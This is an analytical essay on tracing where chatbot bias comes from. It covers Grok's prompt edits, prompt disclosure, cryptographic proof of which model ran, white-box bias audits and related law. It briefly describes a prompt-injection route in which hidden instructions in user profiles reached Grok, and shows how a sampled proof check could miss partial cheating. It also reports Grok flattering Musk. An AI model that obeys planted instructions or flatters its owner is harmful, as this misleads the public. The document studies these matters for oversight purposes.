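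This is the best supported of xAI's explanations, because an outsider had inferred it first from visible evidence. xAI could have tested it further by telling Grok that another company had built it. If Grok had then looked up that company's owner, the explanation would have been right. If it had still looked up Musk, the cause might have been a specific preference from training, or Grok might have learned its identity too well for one sentence to change it.

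xAI fixed a related fault at the same time. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. So an answer that had come from a bad prompt one week came from retrieval the next.

### November 2025 and August 2026: blaming the users

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. For example, it said that Musk would have "built a more resilient Soviet state faster" (PC Gamer, *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best*). Musk attributed the praise to manipulation of the bot through "adversarial prompting".

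Users were certainly competing to ask absurd questions, but that explains the subjects better than the answers. A chatbot asked who would have run the Soviet Union best doesn't have to choose Musk. An auditor could have put other famous people's names into the same questions. If Grok had praised whoever the user named, the flattery was general, and Musk's explanation would look reasonable. If it had praised only Musk, the slant was specific to him, and the next step would have been to run the questions without the system prompt. The model version also mattered, because xAI released Grok 4.1 that month. The slant could even have come from the same tendency that led Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions, without anyone having asked for praise.

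In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child abuse material and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the bot was repeating text from users' profiles. Prompt injection, the cause Grok blamed, means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. Grok gave this explanation when users asked, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), so it deserves no more trust than any other model's account of itself.

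In this case, though, other evidence supports the explanation. The accusations matched text in the profiles, and some profile details had reached the model before. In December 2024, Willison described a security report by Johann Rehberger, which found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. Attackers could therefore write hidden instructions that took effect only for particular users. xAI had closed Rehberger's reports, classing the issues as merely "Informational". An investigator can test the explanation by asking the same question from an account with the text in its profile and from one without it. If only the first produces the accusation, the profile is the cause. The users wrote the falsehood, but xAI chose to include profile text in the model's input.

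### What publishing the prompts settled

xAI's repository made one valuable experiment possible. *The New York Times* took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts from different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the results. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. Without xAI's public-facing prompt, the answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, The Decoder reports.

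If the model stayed the same throughout, the differences must come from the prompts or random variation. The Decoder attributes the slant to "deliberate editorial choices". That is reasonable for the lines about the media and political correctness, which somebody wrote and published after Musk complained about Grok's answers. It is less convincing for the one-third of answers that moved left. The experiment also couldn't recreate the live bot of 8 July, because the lines that xAI blamed weren't in the published history.

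The statistical test on Grok 4 described earlier also relied on a published prompt. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only xAI and Anthropic, out of eight companies, disclosed system prompts for their leading models. xAI's published prompts covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. They also included text that xAI adds before API requests, so even the "unprompted" Grok in the *Times* experiment may have had some instructions.

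A repository shows what a company chose to upload, which may differ from what is running. xAI updated its files by hand, and after the July incident Willison suggested automating the updates. An apparent refusal to disclose a prompt can also mislead. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt, the response was "Unable to show system prompt". Grok also generated text agreeing that it had orders to keep the prompt secret. Willison later noted that the cause might be a display fault that hid text containing certain formatting tags.

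The files are also templates, so they have the same weakness as the property website's hypothetical template. Readers could check every published word and still not know what text the software had inserted in the blanks at a particular time.

The repository now seems to be out of date. In late 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed its last update as 2 September. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed the last change as six months old and marked the project inactive. xAI had released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 in the meantime, so either those models used old prompts or xAI hadn't published the new ones. In 2026, Willison wrote in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts for its chat service.

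### Signs of a configuration change

The May incident began abruptly, involved remarks that had nothing to do with the questions, and ended quickly. These are typical signs of a changed configuration, though each has exceptions.

An abrupt start makes a gradual cause unlikely, such as a slow change in what websites say, but the release of a new model could also explain it. Irrelevant remarks can come from training. Willison quotes instructions that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, telling it never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Presumably the model had already been doing so, and OpenAI wrote the instructions to stop it.

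When an incident ends quickly, we learn only that the company had a quick remedy. OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day, and xAI edited Grok 4's prompt before it had finished fixing the model. The May incident is convincing because all three signs appeared together and xAI confirmed the edit.

None of these signs shows who ordered a change or why, but other evidence sometimes does. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk publicly promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Musk's promise connects him to the new answer, which would have looked the same if an engineer had changed it on a whim.

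The equivalent evidence for February and May would be edit logs, approvals and internal messages, which xAI holds. Its claim that individual employees acted without permission may well be true. If so, one person changed what Grok told the public without approval in February, and someone bypassed the review process in May.

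## What would have to be disclosed for outsiders to check the cause?

xAI's edit logs could show who changed Grok's prompt, but they are only one of the records a company could open up. For attribution, a disclosure is useful if it lets an outsider rule out a rival explanation. Here is what six proposals would do for the tenant who suspects the property website:

| Disclosure | What an outsider could rule out | What stays open |
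|---|---|---|
| The full system prompt | After a replay, the published text as the cause | Unpublished text and every other component |
| A dated log of all changes | Components that stayed the same when the slant appeared | A slant that was there from the start |
| An endpoint serving the model alone | The model as the whole cause, if its answers are balanced | Which addition is responsible |
| Labels for filters and searches | A filter or search, if the answer has no label | Whether the company labels everything |
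| Certification by auditors | Instructions that the auditors forbid | Harmless-looking instructions and later edits |
| Proof of what ran | A secret change of model or prompt | What a hidden prompt says |

The first five depend on the honesty of the company or the auditors. The sixth is meant to remove the need to trust the company, but it is expensive.

### Publishing prompts and their history

Few companies publish their system prompts. When Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts in July 2025 for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, only 32 came from official sources. Of these, 17 were Microsoft's templates for its customers, two came from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, nine came from Anthropic, and four came from xAI. xAI has since stopped updating its repository, so according to Willison, Anthropic is the only major lab still publishing its chat prompts. Anthropic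 omits the web-search versions of those prompts and most instructions about tools.

With the full text, an outsider can run the replay test described earlier. Reading the prompt alone is not enough. Neumann and colleagues point out that models don't follow prompts reliably, especially in long conversations, and that words such as "fair" and "neutral" can mean different things to the company, the user and the model. An instruction to be neutral about rent control might make one model list both sides and another decline the question.

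They also propose change logs that record what changed, when, why and on whose authority. Existing prompt histories show why dates are useful. Anthropic's history shows that Claude's instructions at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, then within months forbade graphic examples. An auditor who noticed new refusals in that period would have had an obvious possible cause to investigate. xAI's history shows that on 9 July 2025 the company removed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and added a similar one three days later.

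With only a log of prompts, outsiders can't rule out a new model or a reconfigured filter on the same day as a prompt change. The log would have to cover every component and record which company made each change. Neumann and colleagues suggest "prompt cards", short documents explaining what the instructions at each layer do, why, and for whom.

### What users asked to see

Neumann and colleagues coded 41 prompts by hand and used a language model to look for themes in the whole collection. They found seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, technical operation, values, and the quality of answers. Most of the collection (1,107 prompts) came from custom GPTs, so it represents small single-purpose bots better than the big chat services.

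They then surveyed 109 English-speaking AI users. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when asking for medical or legal advice, and 11% didn't want it. The most popular times for disclosure were first use (60%), after an update (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%). Overall, users chose the full prompt most often (27%), ahead of a summary (23%), but their preferences varied with the timing. In the settings, 47% of choices were for the full prompt, while at the start of a new chat 39% were for a summary.

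Participants also divided 100 points among seven risks for each topic. The risk of biased answers got 22.9 points for instructions about communication style, compared with 19.7 on average. That worry seems reasonable, since xAI partly blamed an instruction about tone for Grok's antisemitic posts.

The sample is small, and even if it were random, the margin of error on the 89% who wanted some transparency would be about 6 percentage points. The greater support for full prompts than for summaries could easily be due to chance. Many participants were heavy users (44% used AI at least daily), and they had just read an explanation of system prompts. The survey is decent evidence that people like these participants want disclosure, but weak evidence about which form they prefer.

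The form of disclosure matters for attribution because nobody can rerun a prompt from a summary of it. The paper's sample summary describes a prompt that prioritises safety and accuracy, and the property website could truthfully publish the same sentence. Neumann and colleagues suggest showing a summary first and keeping full details in the settings, which would suit both casual users and auditors.

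### Serving the model alone, and labelling the rest

Outsiders could check the cause most directly through an endpoint that serves the website's model without the website's prompt, search or filters. If that endpoint gave balanced answers about rent control, the bias would have to come at least partly from something the website adds. If the deployer rents a standard model, the developer's own interface already offers nearly the same check, although developers may insert text too, as xAI does.

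If the website has fine-tuned the model, the auditor needs both the standard and fine-tuned versions. Suppose 50% of answers from the standard model favour landlords, compared with 71% from the fine-tuned model and 80% from the full service. Fine-tuning adds 21 points, and the prompt, search and filters together add 9. An auditor who had only the first and last figures would see a 30-point gap and might well blame the prompt for all of it.

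Labels could narrow down the cause of the remaining 9 points. Azure labels interrupted answers, but the label may never reach the user. A useful label would reach the user, name the component that acted, and include any rewritten question.

A signature would stop the company from later changing its account, though the company could still sign a false label. *AEX* (2026) proposes a signing scheme that works with existing model interfaces, which it describes as a weaker but more practical aim than proving which model ran.

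### Confidential review

A company that won't publish its prompt could show it to auditors instead. Lin and colleagues propose that, before release, companies submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. Auditors could certify prompts that passed and would return the rest with a detailed report and advice on how to fix them. The public could look up a product's status.

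A certificate would be weaker evidence about the cause of a slant than it seems. AISPA, the method behind the proposal, assesses wording, so the bank's instruction to be brief and cheerful would probably pass even though it made the assistant leave out the risks of a loan. AISPA also excludes instructions essential to the product, and the property website might argue that enthusiasm for property is essential to its own. Auditors could avoid both problems by replaying each prompt and reporting how much it changes the answers on disputed subjects. They would have to repeat the work after every edit, and edits may be only days apart.

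Auditors would also need to be free to publish unfavorable findings. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets. If companies had that control over prompt audits, a lack of published criticism would be weak evidence that the prompts were unbiased.

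### Proving which prompt and model ran

Even a published or certified prompt may not be the one in use. Engineers have two main ways to check.

One option is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware that can run a program and sign a statement about what it ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which one signature covers the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output, so changing any of them would invalidate the signature. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this only shifts the trust to the chip maker, whose keys and firmware must be secure. These environments also have less computing power than the graphics processors that usually run language models. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) therefore proposes splitting the work between the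 trusted environment and the graphics processor.

The other option is cryptography. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model, then supplies a proof that the committed model produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its overhead as 70 to 95 times.

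That is a large overhead, but some earlier systems had a far larger one. *zkComposer* (2026) measured one that took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model had generated in 0.095 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. According to *Sable* (2026), FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens. The average system prompt in the AISPA audit had over 30,000 characters in 2025, or very roughly 7,500 tokens, so the prompt alone would be several times too long.

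Some schemes require less computation. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding 0.97% to the provider's running time for a LLaMA 2 model. However, the paper describes the scheme's security partly in terms of how well it resists tailored attacks, which gives less certainty than a full proof.

Song's design is the most relevant to deployer-imposed bias, because the commitment also covers the hidden system prompt. To save work, it checks only random samples of the computation. If a share s of the computation is wrong, the chance that k checks find a fault is:

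1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Ten checks find a fault 99.9% of the time when half the computation is wrong, but only 65% of the time when a tenth is wrong. By default, Song uses 315 checks and guarantees to catch only cheating that affects at least half the computation or half the words. A company could replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. That limit may be acceptable for catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, but changing one word can reverse an answer about rent control. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the work.

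Even with a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters and a sequence of 152 tokens, one full proof took 65 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A newer version with fewer checks took seven and a half minutes on a larger card, but Song hasn't yet finished the argument that it keeps the company's secrets hidden.

If such proofs became affordable, they could rule out many possible causes. Suppose the property website's assistant became more favourable to landlords while its commitment stayed the same. A new model or an edited prompt would then be an unlikely cause, and the auditor could turn to the search results and filters. Song's proof doesn't show that retrieved pages are true, and it covers a classifier outside the model only if the company commits to the classifier separately.

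The proof also wouldn't reveal what the hidden prompt says. Auditors could read and test the prompt confidentially, then publish its commitment so that anyone could check that the live service still used that prompt. But even a perfect proof can't show that an answer is accurate, or why the model leans one way.

### Looking inside the model

If the evidence points to the underlying model, outsiders with access to its weights can do more than question it and read its answers. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed models' internal representations of gender and race to test whether these affected the models' decisions.

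As a model reads, each layer of the network turns the text into a long list of numbers. For gender, the researchers ran sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral associations through the model and calculated a direction in those numbers that runs from masculine to feminine. They then gave the model a case with no stated gender and adjusted its numbers:

h′ = h − (the part of h along the gender direction) + λv

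h is the original list, v is the gender direction and λ sets the strength, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Subtracting the middle term first removes any gender the model had inferred. The researchers repeated this for 11 values of λ and fitted a straight line to the model's decisions. The decision depends on gender unless the line is flat. For example, if the predicted chance of bad credit falls from 40% at −1 to 35% at 0 and 30% at 1, the slope is −5 points.

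They applied the method to four invented uses of AI:

- In the judicial task, the model decided whether to convict a defendant, or chose between life imprisonment and death, from a single utterance in African American or mainstream white English.
- In credit scoring, it rated 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset.
- In admissions, it assessed university applicants by their grades, activities, recommendation letters and first names.
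- In the medical task, it answered exam questions about patients.

The researchers changed the stated gender, first name, ethnicity or dialect in the text as a black-box comparison. In credit scoring, changing the stated gender moved Llama 3.1 8B's prediction by only 0.69 points, while the internal test gave a slope of 5.11 points. The model rated men as the worse risk in both tests. The comparison is rough because one figure is a gap between two labels and the other is a slope. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, changing the dialect moved the conviction rate by 2.9 points, and the internal test gave 19.7. On admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so the internal test doesn't find bias everywhere.

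The best evidence that the hidden dependence is real comes from another black-box test. When the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names used almost exclusively by men or by women, Llama's gap in credit scoring grew to 4.26 points. An outsider who chose the right inputs could therefore detect the bias.

The judicial results are less convincing. Saul's 19.7 fell to 4.6 when the researchers calculated the race direction from a different set of texts. When they stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points, whereas the internal test had shown the models convicting Black defendants more often. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models may link some of the dialect sentences to a group other than the one in the label. An auditor could report that race affects these models' verdicts, but could not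 say confidently which group it disadvantages.

Running the weights directly rules out the deployer's prompt, search and filters as causes of a bias, but it doesn't show who trained the bias into the model. The study didn't report results for the Mistral model on which Saul is based, so Saul's sensitivity could come from the original model or from its legal training. The method also needs the model's internal numbers, which developers of closed models would have to share with auditors.

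### Objections from deployers

Deployers argue that publishing a prompt helps attackers get around its safeguards. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 73% of participants accepted security as a valid concern and 57% accepted misuse, yet most wanted transparency. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because people extract prompts anyway. A company that relies on a few sensitive lines could show those to auditors and publish the rest.

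The objection about trade secrets and copying is stronger for some parts of a prompt than for others. A competitor might learn a lot from thousands of words on how to run a coding tool, but little from a sentence about how to discuss rent control. Companies could publish their instructions on opinions, sources and tone, and let auditors review the rest confidentially. But outsiders then couldn't replay the whole prompt and would have to rely on the auditors' replay.

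Some prompts are too long for most users to read, though a change log is shorter. An auditor can use a computer to search a long prompt or compare two versions, and a journalist who finds the crucial sentence can tell everyone else.

Publishing prompts could also draw attention away from training. If the property website published a harmless prompt, users might assume that its assistant was neutral even though the slant was in the weights, perhaps from the website's own training. This is a good reason to provide an endpoint without the prompt as well, but a weak reason to keep the prompt secret, because outsiders who can't see it can't easily tell that the slant comes from training. To investigate further, outsiders would need to know what the developer rewarded in training and what it told the people who rated answers. OpenAI disclosed some of this about GPT-4o when it named the thumbs-up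 signal as a likely cause of the flattery.

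## What does the law ask about where a bias came from?

Companies make few of these disclosures voluntarily, so outsiders often need the law to get them. Laws differ in what someone must prove. Under some, a false answer is nearly enough by itself. Others depend on who controlled the component that produced the answer, or on whether anyone intended the result.

### When a false answer is nearly enough

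The invented refund policy mentioned at the start came from Air Canada's chatbot. It told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight, which contradicted the airline's actual policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 for failing to take reasonable care.

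Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but the customer still won, relying mainly on a screenshot, the real policy and proof of the loss. The result would probably have been the same whether the model had invented the discount or the retrieval system had found an outdated page. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that someone harmed by a false answer can sometimes win without knowing which component caused it.

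Defamation law in the United States requires more. Mark Walters, mentioned earlier in connection with the blocked names, sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because it found that Walters hadn't shown negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce invented answers and had warned users about them. The cause of the error therefore mattered indirectly. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to say what the company should have done differently, which is hard without knowing how the system works. Someone who had already complained and then got the same false answer again would probably have a stronger case.

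### What counts as "intentionally encoding" a bias?

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, restricts which language models US federal agencies may buy. Its first principle covers a model's answers, which must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second requires neutrality and concerns intent. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

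Neither the order nor the government's guidance on it defines "intentionally encode". In the earlier example, the developer that rewarded one side of a border dispute would break the rule on an ordinary reading, but the one whose raters happened to live in large cities would not, even if its model were more slanted. The rule names only developers, so it is unclear whether it applies to a company that adds a slanted prompt to someone else's model.

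The exception makes this partly a disclosure rule. The order directs the government's budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A vendor that told its model to favour one policy might therefore comply if it disclosed the instruction, but would not if it hid it.

The order also assumes a cause that outsiders couldn't establish. It says that a major model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings, because of how its developer trained it. This evidently refers to Gemini, and Google's explanation didn't specify whether the fault was in the model, its instructions or a rewriting step.

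### What must vendors document?

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies how to apply the order. The memo, known as M-26-04, covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems. Agencies must always ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad answers, and a summary card describing the model, system or data. A vendor could supply all four without revealing a system prompt.

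An agency that wants more may also ask for:

- system prompts, especially instructions on handling uncertain or disputed information
- the types of output that filters restrict
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- any changes made to comply with the rules of another government, whether a foreign country or a US state
- any prompts, filters, classifiers or fine-tuning added by a vendor that didn't develop the model

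Only the last item separates deployer-imposed bias from trained-in bias. Suppose an agency buys a benefits assistant from a reseller that has instructed the model to keep people from filing unnecessary appeals. The developer's model card could be accurate and still omit this instruction. With the reseller's prompt, the agency could run the model with and without the instruction and measure the difference.

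The memo doesn't require that test. Agencies need only consider asking for updated documents when a vendor adds new features or components, so a later prompt edit could go unreported. An agency that buys through a reseller may get little information if the developer won't cooperate.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate their own products. An earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not. Users' complaints also usually go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest in handling them. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for stricter rules, but these gaps are visible in the memo. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for attributing bias, because a vendor could test the model alone, then sell it with a prompt and filters added.

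The required documents can also lack detail. Hickok notes that xAI's updated model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". xAI signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025, before the memo, and agencies must revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the budget office that using Grok violated the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

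Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product.

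The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed going further in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of a clause for its AI contracts. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), that draft let the government test a system for bias at any time without revealing its methods, and suspend or end the use of any system that failed. Secret tests are harder for a vendor to game, but without seeing the questions, the vendor can't easily show that a bad result came from a retrieved page or another company's model.

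The first draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was unbiased. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June 2026 version drops this qualifier, so contractors must ensure that the system is unbiased. A reseller could then be liable for bias that the developer trained into the system, even if the reseller had checked for it. The new version does, though, give each role in the supply chain its own clause. Comments on it closed on 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

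### Officials who inferred intent from answers

In a letter to Microsoft dated 9 July 2025, Bailey (2025), then Missouri's attorney general, inferred a design choice from chatbots' answers to one question. A campaign group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey also wrote to Google, OpenAI and Meta, citing a state law against deceptive business practices.

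The letter asked whether Microsoft had a policy of designing or coaching its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. These questions separate intent from effect. The letter also demanded all documents about the training data, weighting or design that had led to Trump's ranking. That demand assumes someone recorded why the chatbot gave that answer, but if the ranking came from patterns in billions of words of training text, there is probably no such record.

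The evidence was also very weak. If the five chatbots that answered had ranked the presidents at random, three or more would have put Trump last about 6% of the time. If the agreement wasn't chance, it suggests a shared cause, such as similar training text, more than a decision at any one company. The attorney general's office was inconsistent about which three chatbots ranked Trump last. The letter includes Copilot, whereas the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

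The legal basis was doubtful too. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago says an official can't threaten a consumer protection case to change how a company's product ranks a president, citing the Supreme Court's unanimous 2024 ruling in *NRA v. Vullo*. Evelyn Douek of Stanford adds that such letters can work even if no case goes to court, because companies may prefer to appease the officials or avoid having embarrassing emails published. Platformer also notes that Bailey hadn't written to xAI, whose chatbot had just called itself MechaHitler.

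Sixteen members of Congress from both parties wrote to xAI on 21 July (U.S. Senate, 2025). They had far better evidence than Bailey, since Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. They asked how xAI limits bias in its training data, what tests it runs before an update, and whether it had followed its usual process in May and July.

These questions are useful for judging how careful xAI was, but they are poorly suited to finding the cause. Nine days before the letter, xAI had blamed old instructions that a code change restored on 7 July. The questions are instead about the update that Musk announced on 4 July, so xAI could have answered them truthfully without discussing the 7 July change. The letter also doesn't request the old prompt, the edit logs or the results of xAI's ablations, which would have let Congress check xAI's explanation. xAI could have refused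 to provide them, though, because the letter was only a request.

### How does EU law divide responsibility?

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties mainly by role. A company that develops a general-purpose model must document its training, including the main design choices, where the data came from and how the company looked for bias. Regulators can demand this documentation. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and must publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

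The Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The property website would probably count as the "provider" of a system built on someone else's model, because it offers the assistant under its own name. Since August 2026, its main duty has been to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. It doesn't have to show them its system prompt. Stricter duties on data quality and record-keeping apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A chatbot that discusses rent control wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

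Fine-tuning can add a bias that neither the model's developer nor its deployer has to document. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The property website could train a preference for landlords into a rented model with a tiny fraction of that. The developer's file would describe the model without the slant, and the website wouldn't have to produce a file of its own.

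The Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access, but its strictest rules cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must already assess risks to elections and public debate, pay for an independent audit every year, and explain the design and logic of their algorithms if regulators ask. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study such risks.

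X is one of the platforms covered, so the law plausibly covers Grok's public replies there. Microsoft's Bing is covered as a search engine. The researchers who found that Copilot blocked election questions unevenly across languages had to infer how the block worked from Copilot's answers and the web page's code. Access under this law might have let them see the blocking rules, although it is uncertain whether "data" includes a system prompt or a blocklist. A stand-alone chatbot is covered only if it qualifies as a large platform or search engine, and the property website would be much too small.

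### Prison for rewriting a prompt

In the Shanghai case, both the component and the intent mattered. The two developers had rewritten their companion app's prompts themselves, and Lin and colleagues say the purpose was to mass-produce prohibited content for profit.

Lin and colleagues conclude that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt. That goes further than the case they describe, in which two people were easy to hold responsible because they deliberately wrote prompts to produce banned material. The ruling doesn't settle what should happen to a bank whose request for brief, cheerful answers makes its assistant leave out the risks of a loan.

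### A developer's influence as a security risk

In September 2026, a US appeals court treated a developer's power to shape its own model as a security risk, whatever the developer's motives. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) arose because Anthropic wouldn't drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

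Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and others with bad intentions. The court disagreed, by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for any reason. The majority wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

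Anthropic also said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". If the department ran its own fixed copy of Claude, it could test that copy thoroughly and rule out hidden changes, but no test could show how Anthropic would train the next version.

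Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade association, warns that the ruling lets the government pressure suppliers over ordinary licence terms. Its members have an interest in the matter, but the breadth of the definition is a problem. The majority's reading could cover any developer, because all developers shape their models through training.

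The ruling is also somewhat at odds with the executive order on bias. Under the order, a developer's intent matters and openness can excuse a built-in judgment, but the majority reads the 2018 law as making intent irrelevant, and Anthropic's openness about its restrictions didn't help it.

In August, a California court had reached the opposite result about a parallel designation under a narrower law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the court examined the government's motive, called the government's record "slim", and found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The appeals court said it did not disagree with how the California court applied the narrower law's definition of the risk. But it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because the company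 refused a contract term, not because it supports more regulation of AI. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, so the exclusion remained in place.

### What evidence would each rule need?

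| Rule | What someone has to show | What black-box tests can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, as in the Air Canada case | A false answer, a loss and a lack of care | The answer, and how often it recurs |
| US order: truthfulness | Untruthful answers | Most of the evidence |
| US order: neutrality | A slant that a developer chose and didn't reveal | The slant, but not the choice |
| EU AI Act: model developers | Missing or inadequate documentation | A reason to demand the file |
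| Shanghai case | Who wrote the prompt, and why | Signs that a prompt changed the answers |
| US supply-chain law, as the majority reads it | A developer's power to restrict or alter its product | Refusals and changes between versions |

Black-box tests are most useful when the rule applies to the answers themselves. When it applies to a component of the system, a regulator can compare services to decide whose records to request first. If the benefits assistant discourages appeals in 60% of its answers and the same model does so in 5% when rented directly, the regulator should start with the reseller's prompt, search setup and filters.

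Proving intent usually requires edit logs, internal messages or witnesses, but a good test can help. Once the agency has sent the reseller those figures and the sentence that causes the gap, the reseller can no longer say it didn't know. If the sentence is still there six months later, the agency has evidence that the reseller chose to keep it, even if the original wording was an accident.
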